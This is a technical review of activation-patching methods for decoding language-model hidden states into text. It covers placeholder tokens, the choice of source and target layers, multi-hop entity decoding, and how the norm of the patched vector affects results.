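Ardoin and colleagues used the Unicode replacement character, which software shows when it cannot decode a character, as their placeholder. It is unlikely to suggest any particular meaning, and the tokenizer always turns it into exactly one token. Patching the placeholder raised the model's accuracy on the test questions from 34% to 85%, close to the 87% it achieved with the full instruction. Other placeholders gave only slightly different results, and they conclude that the choice matters little as long as the token is neutral and the tokenizer treats it consistently.

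That conclusion may not carry over to free-text decoding at higher layers. When the vector is patched in at layer 2, later tokens read the original placeholder in only about two layers, so the effect should be small. The answers are also short, and the vector comes from a network trained for the task. These conditions don't hold when someone patches a raw hidden state into layer 10 and decodes it into a sentence.

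It is worth checking in any case that the placeholder is tokenized consistently, because a tokenizer may merge a letter with the quotation mark or space next to it, or turn several X's in a row into fewer tokens than expected. The patch then overwrites more or less of the prompt than the researcher intended. Looking up the placeholder's token index is safer than counting characters.

Neutral tokens may also make contamination harder to detect. Later tokens can still attend to the original placeholder, although a neutral one gives them less information. When "x" contaminates an answer, the output often mentions a variable or a placeholder, so the researcher can discard it. Contamination from a token with no clear meaning might instead produce a vague but plausible description.

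### Where in the prompt

Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the placeholder's position determines which words of the prompt can use the vector. In *Patchscopes*, the placeholder comes last, so it can attend to the examples or the start of the sentence, but no other word of the prompt can use the vector. In *SelfIE*, the whole opening of the reply comes after the placeholders, so those words can use the vector before the model generates anything, although they also attend to the original "X" in the first three layers.

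The meaning prompt of Kharlapenko and colleagues has a placeholder in both the question and the reply. The first is at the end of the question, so only tokens in the reply can attend to the vector there. The second is a few tokens before the answer.

None of these papers tests the same vectors in all three positions. Ardoin and colleagues did vary the position in their compression task, and accuracy fell as they moved the patch away from the placeholder, whether towards the beginning of the text or towards the answer. But a patch at another position overwrites another token, which may be part of the question or the chat format. The drop may come from losing that token, so the result supports using a dedicated placeholder more than it supports putting the placeholder in any particular position.

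A trained decoder may not need a placeholder token. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain SAE features from vectors injected at the last four tokens of the formatted prompt, which include the cue for the model to begin its reply. The model can adapt to this disturbance because the prompt is the same in training and in use, but a frozen model might fail to recognize whose turn it is.

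Putting the placeholder at the very start of the text could disrupt the whole run. In many language models, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others, and later tokens attend to it heavily, whatever the token is. Patching would replace that state with a vector of ordinary norm. Chen and colleagues describe their method with a placeholder at index 0, but in their experiments the markers of the chat format come before it.

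There is little direct evidence on this point. Ardoin and colleagues saw accuracy fall towards the beginning of the text, which is consistent with it, but accuracy also fell in the other direction. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* discards feature activations on the beginning-of-text token because many of them are spurious. However, the paper attributes this to an SAE trained without that token, and the problem concerns reading from this position rather than writing to it. Still, keeping the beginning-of-text token and a few ordinary tokens in front of the placeholder has no downside.

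### How many copies

Chen and colleagues don't explain why they use five placeholders. Their ablations vary the target layer and model size but not the number of placeholders, and they don't test it in the appendix either. Five worked, but we can't tell from this paper whether one or ten would work better.

There is a plausible reason for using several. Attention distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions that a token can read. Suppose a later token gives a single placeholder the weight w. If n copies are equally attractive to it, their combined weight is

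n·w / (1 + (n − 1)·w)

For w = 0.1 and n = 5, this is about 0.36, so the copies together get more than three times the attention of a single one. In practice the copies aren't quite identical, because they have different positions and the later ones can attend to the earlier ones.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that language models tend to give tokens roughly equal weight, and that a single token rarely determines a whole explanation. The paper uses this to explain a slight improvement from injecting the vector more strongly, but it would be an equally good reason to inject the vector more than once.

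However, extra copies don't reduce contamination. With five placeholders, the layers below the target layer contain five original X's, and by the same formula these also get more attention.

Only one informal test has varied the number of copies. The reader who tested Gemma's special tokens also repeated the placeholder 10 to 50 times and added the word "Explain". The explanations were no better, and at higher scales they were vaguer than with two copies. The reader had separately found that adding "Explain" could make the output worse, so the repetition may not be the cause.

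In some prompts, such as the meaning prompt and the repeat prompt, the placeholder appears several times, and the patch has to cover every copy. If the code misses one, the model processes an ordinary "X" at that position in every layer, which is worse than contamination from a late patch.

The patch also has to last while the model generates. Overwriting the placeholders at every forward pass, as Chen and colleagues do, is necessary if the software recomputes the whole prompt for each new token. Otherwise the first token would come from the patched prompt and the rest from a prompt with a plain "X" in it, and the output would look just like contamination. Most software instead caches what attention needs from earlier positions, so one overwrite during the first pass is enough. Repeating it can then do damage, because each later pass contains only the newest token, and code that always patches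 "the last position" would replace every new token's hidden state with the same vector.

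## Which source layer to read

The hidden state at a given position changes from layer to layer, so the source layer affects what can be decoded. In the lowest layers, the vector mostly represents the token itself. A few layers higher, it represents the word or phrase that the token completes, because attention has added information from earlier tokens. In the upper layers, it increasingly represents the token the model is about to predict. These stages overlap, and their depth varies with the model, the position in the text and the decoding method.

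### From the token to the phrase

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the description prompt to follow a name through the lower layers. They ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and decoded the vector at the last token of the name after each layer:

| Source layer | What the model described | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One of the countries that make up the UK | Wales |
| 3 | A European country | Wales |
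| 4 | A title for queens, whether they reign themselves or are married to a king | "Princess of Wales", loosely |
| 5 | The title that a Prince of Wales's wife receives | "Princess of Wales" |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles | The whole name |

All the rows come from the same position, at the end of the name. The second run does not contain the name, so its upper layers cannot look up the missing words, but the model can still guess them. A model given only "Princess of Wales" might well name Diana, so the last row does not prove that the word "Diana" had reached the end of the name.

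Shorter names need fewer layers. "Will Smith" decodes to the actor from layer 3 in Vicuna 13B and from layer 2 in Pythia 12B. Below those layers, Vicuna describes the Smithsonian and Pythia describes the gun maker Smith & Wesson. "Alexander the Great" takes five layers in Pythia, and earlier layers give outputs about Great Britain and the Wall Street Crash. If a decoding describes something that shares only the last word of the phrase, the source layer is probably too low.

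To measure the trend, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities. They decoded each name from the first 10 layers, using a target prompt with three demonstrations, and compared the output with a short description from Wikipedia. Their main measure was RougeL, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In Vicuna 7B and 13B, the scores rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell. Two other measures of similarity showed much the same trend.

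Rare subjects scored much lower than popular ones, but this may be weak evidence about decoding, since a model can't describe a person it has no information about. The drop in scores after layer 5 is also hard to interpret, because the target layer increased along with the source layer and placeholder contamination may have contributed.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by always patching into the input layer. They studied words that the tokenizer splits, such as "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". They ran Llama2-7B on each word with the 100 tokens before it, copied the vector at the word's last token, and asked the model to repeat the word twice. They counted a decoding as successful only if the model produced the whole word.

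The success rate began to rise around layer 3 or 4, reached 64% at layers 5 to 7 and then declined. Contamination cannot explain this decline, because the model never processed the original placeholder. The success rate also rose and then fell in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

At least one layer worked for 77.4% of the words, 13 percentage points more than the best single layer. Chance probably explains little of this, because few random outputs would repeat a rare word exactly. The best layer seems to differ from word to word, so a sweep over source layers can recover words that a fixed layer misses.

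Kaplan and colleagues also looked at how the whole word forms. In layers 1 and 2, a word's last token attends much more to the token before it than an ordinary single-token word does. This attention then drops sharply, and the MLPs continue forming the word. In a test on words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", Kaplan and colleagues removed the few MLP updates that pointed to the full word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

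### Attributes of a subject

Once the model has identified a subject, a relation prompt can be used to extract one of its attributes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with GPT-J 6B at every source layer. They used triplets such as "United States", "largest city of" and "New York City". For each triplet, they sampled five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, cut each to at most 20 tokens, and copied the vector at the subject's last token.

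After they dropped facts that the model could not complete and tasks with fewer than 15 examples, 12 tasks with 1,453 data points remained. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to predict the attribute from the same vector. These are some of the results, averaged over all source layers:

| Task | Probe | Patching | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% | Patching |
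| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patching |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% | Patching |
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patching |
| Product's company | 58.9% | 63.2% | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | Neither |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe |

Overall, patching was significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. The scoring favored patching by counting it as correct if any target layer gave the answer.

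The probe's lack of data probably explains part of the margin. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points, and a probe can only predict answers that occur in its training set. Most chief executives run one company, so the name needed for a test example may never have appeared in training. The probe's 5% on that task is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left several other tasks with similarly distinctive answers, such as capital cities, out of the main comparison, and the probe scored zero on those.

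The significance tests are also less strict than they look, because they compare the two methods layer by layer, and neighbouring layers of the same model are far from independent. A tiny p-value here means that one method was ahead at most depths, but the result may not hold for other companies or countries.

Patching's accuracy depends strongly on the source layer. It was consistently more accurate than the probe in the early layers and at least as accurate in the middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it did worse were in the late layers, where its accuracy declined. A task's average across layers is therefore a poor estimate of what patching can achieve at a well-chosen source layer.

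The probe may do so much worse than patching in the early layers because it uses only the vector, whereas in patching the rest of the second run can supply facts about the subject.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the late decline occurs because the model is trained to predict the next token. In their explanation, the vectors shift towards this prediction in the upper layers, and the attribute becomes harder to access. After "United States", for example, the next word might be "Congress", and knowing the largest city doesn't help predict it.

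The experiment did not directly test this hypothesis. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) provide some support for it. They decoded attributes with a linear method and found no decline in late layers when the attribute was the next token.

### Lost, or only out of reach

When decoding from a late layer fails, updates in the preceding layers may have overwritten the information, so that no method could recover it from that layer. Or the information may still be in the vector, but in a form that this target prompt and mapping function can't use. In the first case the researcher has to read an earlier layer, while in the second a different target layer or a learned mapping might help.

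Ghandeharioun and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that a more expressive mapping function might recover the attribute, but they left this for others to test. Their probe provides some evidence for this explanation. Where it beats patching in a late layer, the vector presumably still contains information about the attribute, because a simple classifier can use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a general reason to expect such failures: nobody trained the decoding model to turn vectors into text, so the process can distort or lose parts of what the vectors encode.

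Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest the same. Besides patching, they used a version of the logit lens that compares a vector with every token's input embedding. They applied it to single-token words that they had split artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In Llama2-7B, this method became accurate only at about layer 8, and its accuracy peaked at over 80% around layer 15, whereas patching had peaked at layers 5 to 7.

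A peak at layer 15 would be surprising if patching failed beyond layer 7 because the model had discarded the word. But the two methods used different words, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Decoding the same split words with both methods would be a fairer test. The comparison does show that the "best layer" in a paper is specific to the decoding method, rather than a fixed property of the model.

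Trying a second method on the same vectors is therefore a sensible check before concluding that information has gone. If the second method succeeds, at least some of the information remains. If it fails too, the information could still be present in a form that neither method can read.

### Two-step questions

The position of the source token matters as much as the layer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Hopping Too Late* with two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues decoded the hidden states at the end of "Imagine", where the first step could take place, and at the final "is", where the model has to produce the answer.

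They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the text missing, for instance when given only "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

The target prompt was a description prompt with whole sentences, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". Biran and colleagues patched each source layer into every target layer and sampled three outputs each time. A source layer counted as a success if any output gave the right entity. The table shows how often this happened for correctly answered questions, and the average of the first layer at which it did:

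| Model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |

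In all four models, "John Lennon" tends to become decodable at "Imagine" well before "Yoko Ono" does at "is". The other two models Biran and colleagues tested, LLaMA 2 7B and Pythia 12B, follow the same order. This fits the general pattern that models resolve phrases in lower layers and predict the next token in higher ones.

In some of the successes at "Imagine", the model may have recognized only the song and not yet worked out "the performer of Imagine". A good description of the song would probably mention John Lennon anyway.

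The table also shows that layer settings don't transfer well between models. The bridge entity first appears at "Imagine" about 17% of the way up Pythia 6.9B and 28% of the way up LLaMA 3 8B, although both have the same number of layers. In LLaMA 3 70B, it first appears about 34% of the way up. A researcher who copied layer 8 from a 13B model would often read the 70B model at too early a layer, and scaling the layer number to the model's depth would only partly correct this.

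Researchers can choose source layers more safely by calibrating on the model itself. They can decode a few dozen vectors whose content they already know, taken from the same kind of position as the vectors they want to read, and choose the layers where decoding recovers that content.

Within a model, the first successful layer can also depend on whether the model answers correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" three layers later on average when the model answered wrongly. Biran and colleagues describe this delay as the general pattern, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

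Biran and colleagues also found evidence that the bridge entity can persist in late layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, the successes at "Imagine" formed two clusters, one from early source layers and one from late source layers. The late cluster appeared almost only when the vector was patched in after the final layer, which is nearly the same as using the logit lens. In those cases the vector still contained the name, in a form that the unembedding could read but the middle layers apparently could not. Someone who tried only a middle target layer would have concluded that the name was gone.

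A second experiment was more favorable to late vectors. Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position in the same question, and let the model continue. Depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers led to the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong. At the final token, copying upper-layer vectors into low layers gave the best results.

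So lower layers can sometimes use a vector from a much higher layer. However, the model could still use the rest of the question, which is absent when a researcher decodes a vector in an unrelated prompt.

### Longer questions and newer models

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the same decoding procedure to questions with up to four steps, using GPT-J 6B and Llama3-8B. The answer again became much easier to decode from the last token in the deeper layers, but the first layer where it appeared did not always fit the expected order.

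In Llama3-8B, the first bridge entity in a two-step question appeared at the subject (layer 4.6 on average) before the answer appeared at the last token (layer 10.1). For four-step questions the order reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that models can recall a likely answer without working through every step.

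GPT-J does not show this reversal. On four-step questions, the first bridge entity first appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5. These averages come from at most 42 questions, the number of four-step questions for which GPT-J got both the whole question and every step right.

The results for individual questions are less clear-cut than the averages. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-step questions, which is true of the average layers. But in Llama3-8B, the answer came first in 37% of the two-step questions where both entities were decodable, compared with 46% for three steps and 70% for four.

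Lucky guesses could account for some of this. Liu and colleagues note that vectors from shallow layers can produce random text, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. If the right answer is a country, this text may name it by chance. The first successful layer is particularly sensitive to such matches, because each source layer gets many attempts and one lucky output from a shallower layer is enough to lower the result.

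Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion on four-step questions remained in Llama3-8B, but under one version of the filter the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to less than 0.2. Even this filter may keep a lucky guess, since a random sentence about a country can resemble a question about countries. A useful control would score the same outputs against the answers to other questions. If those answers also "appeared" at layer 4, the early successes would be weak evidence that the model had reached the right answer by that layer.

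The success rate at each layer is a more reliable guide to choosing a source layer than the first layer where decoding succeeds. A single correct output at layer 4 is weak evidence, but a success rate that rises over several layers is unlikely to be due to chance.

The late decline also appears in Llama3, a newer model than GPT-J. Li and colleagues found that untrained patching from all 32 layers gave worse average accuracy than patching from only the lower half. They then restricted the evaluation to the first 15 layers. The lower accuracy with all layers agrees with the attribute results of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, though an average over half the model does not show where the decline begins.

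The evidence for larger models is only indirect. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) decodes bridge entities from individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models have 80 layers, but the heads that matter most for multilingual two-step questions lie roughly in layers 15 to 45 of the Llama model and 40 to 75 of the Qwen model. These ranges come from a score of each head's importance, not from decoding hidden states layer by layer, so they shouldn't serve as source-layer settings. The difference between them is another reason not to copy a setting from one model family to another.

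The broad pattern therefore holds from GPT-J to Llama 3. The models resolve phrases in lower layers, and the predicted token is easier to read from higher layers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern remains to be tested on models from 2025 and 2026.

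## Which target layer to write into

A vector from layer 15 can go into layer 15 of the second run, into layer 2, or into any other layer. Researchers have settled this in three ways:

| Rule | Where it appears | Second runs per vector in a 40-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer as the source (ℓ* = ℓ) | Ghandeharioun and colleagues, identity and description prompts; Pal and colleagues | 1 |
| A fixed early layer | Chen and colleagues (layer 3); Kharlapenko and colleagues (layer 2); *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (layer 0) | 1 |
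| A search over every layer | Ghandeharioun and colleagues, relation prompt; Biran and colleagues | 40 |

The search is the safest rule for an experiment with known answers, but it is the least useful for an unknown vector because it produces 40 different texts and gives the researcher no obvious way to pick the right one. The researcher then has to use one of the other two rules, or first run the search on vectors with known answers and keep the setting that worked.

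### What early and late target layers cost

After the patch, the model has L − ℓ* layers left. These layers may have to combine the vector with the words of the target prompt, retrieve a fact, and carry the result to the position where the model generates its answer. An identity prompt requires little of this, but "The largest city in x" requires more computation because the model has to get from a country to a city.

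A late target layer may leave too few layers for this work. A patch after the final layer has no effect if the placeholder is in the middle of the prompt, because no later layer reads the patched state. A late target also increases placeholder contamination.

Early target layers avoid these problems but receive a vector unlike those they normally process. The lowest layers usually work on vectors close to token embeddings and help assemble words and names from tokens. A vector from layer 20 already represents an assembled phrase, along with context and perhaps a guess at the next token. It also usually has a different norm from the vectors at layer 2, a problem the next section covers.

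### The grid for attributes

For each task in their attribute experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also plot the success rate of every combination of source and target layer in GPT-J 6B, which has 28 layers. Success is highest when both layers are roughly in the lower half of the model, and it drops when either layer is late.

Each cell of this grid gives the success rate for one fixed pair. These rates are more useful for choosing a setting than the accuracies in the main comparison, which allow any target layer.

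Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the drop for late source layers to the shift towards next-token prediction, and the drop for late target layers to placeholder contamination. Contamination is plausible here because they accept an answer anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens, and it can affect all of these except the first.

But the same drop would occur if the model had too few layers left after the patch to compute the answer. With a patch after layer 25, GPT-J has three layers left to get from "United States" to "New York City". Scoring only the first generated token would help separate the two explanations. If first-token accuracy also fell at late target layers, contamination could not be the whole cause.

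### The grid for two-step questions

The second grid comes from an attempt to correct wrong answers. A model may know that Microsoft created Visual Basic and that Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive, yet fail to name "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". Ghandeharioun and colleagues split such questions into two prompts for Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model:

1. They ran "the company that created Visual Basic" as the source prompt and copied the vector at its last token.
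2. They ran "The current CEO of" as the target prompt and wrote the vector over its last token, "of".
3. They let the model generate up to 20 tokens and checked whether the right name appeared.

There is no separate placeholder here. If the vector represents Microsoft, the model can treat it as the subject of the second step.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna could complete both steps separately. Vicuna answered 9 of the 46 (19.57%) correctly when given the whole question as ordinary text, and 23 (50%) with patching. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the ordinary question gave 35.71%. That percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 46, but it matches 15 out of 42, so this baseline may use a slightly different set.

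The comparison gives patching a large advantage, because patching counts as correct if any of the 1,600 layer pairs works, while each other method gets one attempt. Patching also relies on the researchers knowing where to split the question. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a rival to step-by-step prompting.

In the grid, vectors from most source layers worked best when the target layer was between 6 and 16, about 15% to 40% of the way up the model. Patching also succeeded more often on average when the target layer was at or below the source layer (ℓ* ≤ ℓ).

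The second finding partly follows from the first. Suppose target layers 6 to 16 worked equally well for all 40 source layers, and no other target layer worked. Three quarters of the successful pairs would then have the target at or below the source, because most source layers are above layer 16. So the second finding is weak evidence that moving a vector downwards helps in itself.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by a late target layer, the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and copied the result to the last position, so a new subject can no longer change it. When the two halves are separate prompts, a simpler reason is that the patch replaces the state at "of", including whatever that position had gathered from "The current CEO". The remaining layers have to gather it again and then find the name.

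The exact limits of 6 and 16 deserve little weight, because only the 23 questions with at least one successful pair can contribute to the grid, and 33 of the original 46 go from a food to its country, then to that country's capital, largest city, language or currency. But the preference for low target layers agrees with a larger experiment by Biran and colleagues, who got the best results at the final token by copying upper-layer vectors into low layers.

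### The TextWorld sweep

Chen and colleagues write into layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. They tested target layers with the TextWorld scenarios, where the model has to tell which of two opposite states an object is in. In one scenario, the player is in a bedroom with a closed wooden door, and the options are "closed" and "open".

The source prompt tells the model to track the states closely because a question will follow. It ends with the object's name, and the vector comes from there. The target prompt names the object and the two states in random order but leaves out the scenario, so any information about the door must come from the vector or from a guess about doors in general.

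Patching's 60% to 80% accuracy on these scenarios comes from target layer 3. The linear probe that did about as well after training on 100 samples learns a matrix W and scores each state by how well the vector h matches the model's own encoding of a sentence such as "wooden door is closed". If c₊ is the encoding for the true state and c₋ the one for the false state, the probe is right when

c₊ᵀWh > c₋ᵀWh

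Chen and colleagues removed shortcuts from the data so that a probe given only the object or only the scenario could do no better than chance.

Accuracy rose with the source layer, so vectors from high in the 80-layer model were still usable at layer 3, at least for choosing between two given states. In the attribute experiment, however, late source layers did worse. The difference may come from which text was likely to come next. The door's state is a likely continuation after "wooden door" at the end of a text about the states of objects, but a country's largest city rarely follows the country's name.

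Chen and colleagues then varied the target layer and averaged the results over source layers. Accuracy was generally higher for target layers below 20, the lowest quarter of the model. They suggest that with a later patch, the information may not reach the last token in time. This is a bigger problem in their prompt than in a relation prompt, because the placeholders are in the user's message and the answer comes only after the opening words of the reply. Attention in the layers above ℓ* has to move all the information from the placeholders to the position where the answer begins.

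The sweep supports a range of target layers more than it supports layer 3 in particular. The best target layer may also differ between a vector from layer 10 and one from layer 70, and averaging over source layers could hide that difference.

A quarter of the depth would be layer 8 in a 32-layer model, but Chen and colleagues ran this sweep only on the 70B model. The 7B and 13B versions did worse on TextWorld, apparently because they more often failed to choose between the two states as instructed, rather than because of the layer. This happened in about 27% of the 7B model's replies and 18% of the 13B model's, compared with 4% of the 70B model's. When the smaller models did choose, they were about as accurate as the 70B model. Counting unusable replies separately from wrong ones can therefore help anyone tuning the target layer on a small model avoid blaming the layer for a problem with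 the prompt.

### Why the identity prompt can use the same layer

These results all favour low target layers. However, when the target layer was the same as the source layer, the identity prompt beat both lenses from layer 10 upwards, including at layers well into the upper half of the model.

The main reason is that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the identity prompt on a single token, which comes straight from the patched position. This means the information does not have to move to another position, and contamination is not a problem.

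Predicting the model's next token was also an easy task for a late vector. In a 40-layer model, ten layers remain after layer 30 to turn a vector into that token, and patching the vector into layer 30 leaves the same ten. A relation prompt instead requires a computation that the source run may never have started, such as finding the largest city of a country that the text only mentions.

When ℓ* = ℓ, the vector also has roughly the format and length that the next layer normally receives, so the same-layer rule makes sense for finding out what a model was about to output. The contaminated outputs for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onwards suggest that the rule works less well for generating a description.

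Even for the identity prompt, the best target layer may not be the one the vector came from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not publish a full grid of source and target layers for this prompt within one model, but they published one for patching from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. They used the Vicuna and Pythia families and converted vectors between the two models with a learned linear map and offset. The estimate matched the predicted token in up to about 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. The match rate was consistently higher when the source and target depths were the same, but writing into an early layer of the larger model seemed to be the most effective.

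That result does not show that a raw vector from layer 30, patched without a mapping function, would work well at layer 3. The learned maps had already converted the vectors into something closer to the target layer's usual input.

Recent papers still use the same-layer rule. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies hidden states from a run in which the model reasons step by step and writes each one into the same layer of a second run, at the last position of a prompt that asks for a direct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and records whether each patched state leads to the correct answer.

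The conditions resemble those of the identity prompt, because the first token of the answer comes directly from the patched position. However, the target prompt also contains the question, which the layers above the patch can attend to again, so a correct answer does not have to come from the vector alone.

### Whether the layers share one representation

Writing into a fixed early layer works only if early layers can use vectors taken from later ones, as the shared-representation hypothesis of Chen and colleagues predicts.

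The grids support a weak version of this. Early target layers can use vectors from middle layers without a mapping function, and in the two-step experiment they can use vectors from most layers this way. If each layer had its own format, patching should fail nearly everywhere except where the source and target layers are the same.

Comparisons across source and target layers are less useful for testing the strong claim that a vector would work equally well whichever layer it came from. Changing the source layer also changes what the vector encodes, and changing the target layer changes how much computation is left after the patch. When a vector from a late layer fails in an early one, the early layer may be unable to use it, or the vector may mostly encode the next token.

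A cleaner test would use vectors whose content stays the same over several layers. In Vicuna 13B, for example, "James Bond" decodes correctly at every layer from 2 to 9. A researcher could write the vector from each of these layers into layer 2 and compare the descriptions. Similar accuracy for all of them would support a shared representation, while a steady decline with distance from layer 2 would count against it.

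*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* comes closer to such a test. It trains an adapter to produce descriptions of SAE features. The adapter is a small function that rescales a vector and adds a fixed offset before the patch. The features come from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the target is always layer 0. One version of the experiment uses a separate adapter for each source layer, and the other uses a single adapter that receives no information about a vector's source layer.

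A description succeeds if a text written to fit it activates the feature. The separate adapters succeeded for 64.7% of the features and the single adapter for 65.7%, compared with 41.0% without training. If each layer had its own format, the single adapter should have done worse.

The paper offers two explanations. Directions may keep much the same meaning from layer to layer, or the offset may work like a general instruction that improves the model's descriptions of any vector. The second can explain some of the improvement over untrained patching. But the offset is the same for every feature, so it carries no information about which feature is being described. That information has to come from the vector's direction, which the adapter leaves unchanged apart from adding the offset.

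Other evidence limits how similar the layers can be. Biran and colleagues could decode the group of late vectors in LLaMA 2 13B almost only after the final layer. The embedding also seems to be a special case, since *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that cosine similarity stays fairly stable from one layer to the next after the first layer. This would favour writing after layer 1 or 2 instead of at the embedding, even though it would introduce a little contamination. However, the adapters do work at the embedding.

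Layers seem to use similar enough representations that low layers can decode many vectors from higher layers, though not all, and some better than others. An adapter that only rescales and shifts vectors can work for all 32 layers, so much of the mismatch may come from the vectors' length and a constant offset. However, the adapter results are for SAE features, which are cleaner than hidden states from ordinary text.

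### Sweeps on newer models

Ardoin and colleagues, who compress an instruction into one vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ran the most detailed recent grid search over source and target layers. They trained their compression network for one pass through the data at different pairs of layers and compared training accuracy. A coarse sweep pointed to source layer 10 and target layer 4, and a finer search in that region led to source layer 12 and target layer 2, out of 32 layers.

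Ardoin and colleagues suggest that an early target helps because it leaves more layers to process the vector, the same explanation as in the older experiments. But their vectors are easier to place than raw hidden states, because training chooses the weights of the sum and so can also adjust the vector's length to suit the target layer. A single hidden state patched in unchanged might work better at a different layer.

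They treat the two layer numbers as specific to the model. Their procedure is easier to apply to other models. It starts with a coarse sweep on cases with known answers, followed by a finer one around the best region. The resulting setting can then work for vectors whose content is unknown.

Language models fine-tuned to read activations also tend to receive them early. *Activation Oracles* (2025) adds vectors to the placeholders after the second layer, whichever layer they came from. The prompt states the source layer, as in "Layer 18:", so the decoder can learn to treat layers differently, which the single adapter could not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* keeps the early target and varies the source layer in Qwen3-8B. Its best single source was layer 22, about 62% of the way up. Here too, vectors from the middle or upper middle of the model are added near the bottom, but fine-tuning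 may have taught the decoder to accept them there.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) found little benefit from writing into an earlier layer. It studies two Qwen audio models that fail to recall sounds from earlier in a conversation. The repair experiment takes a hidden state from a successful case, at the layer where a probe reads the answer best, and uses it to replace the hidden state at the last token of a failed case. Writing it eight layers before its source layer improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, which the paper considers negligible.

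The same vector was patched into each target layer, so the weak result at the lower target cannot be due to the vector containing less information. The paper nevertheless concludes that the recoverable information about sounds is concentrated in the middle to upper layers. A likelier explanation for the weak result is that the failed conversation was still in the target run, and attention had eight more layers in which to bring its content back to the patched position. A decoding prompt such as "The largest city in x" contains no other information about what x is, so the extra layers are more likely to help than to overwrite the vector.

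## How long the patched vector should be

A patch copies a vector's length along with its direction. Hidden states are usually much longer in the upper layers than in the lower ones, so a vector from layer 35 can be several times longer than the hidden states normally found at layer 3, where it is patched in. Multiplying the vector by a scale α before the patch changes its length but not its direction. Changing α alone, with the same vector, prompt and layers, can turn a correct description into a fluent description of something else.

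### Why length matters although each layer normalises its input

At first sight, α should make no difference. A layer doesn't compute its updates from the hidden state itself but from a normalised copy. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models, only divides by the root mean square. In both cases, doubling the vector also doubles the number the model divides it by, so

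Norm(αh) = Norm(h) for every α > 0

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first attention step after the patch therefore reads practically the same input at α = 1 and at α = 100.

The difference comes afterwards, because the layer adds its update to the original vector and not to the normalised copy. If attention produces the update a, the new state is αh + a. The next step normalises this sum, and since dividing by α doesn't change a normalised vector,

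Norm(αh + a) = Norm(h + a/α)

So a larger α has the same effect as smaller updates. The scale controls how quickly the layers above the patch overwrite the vector.

An update of length 5 at right angles to the patched vector turns that vector by an angle whose tangent is 5 divided by the vector's length. A vector of length 10 turns by about 27 degrees, and one of length 100 by about 3 degrees. Ten such updates, also at right angles to one another, have a combined length of about 16. Together they turn the long vector by only 9 degrees but the short one by 58, so the short one ends up pointing more towards the sum of the updates than towards what the researcher patched in.

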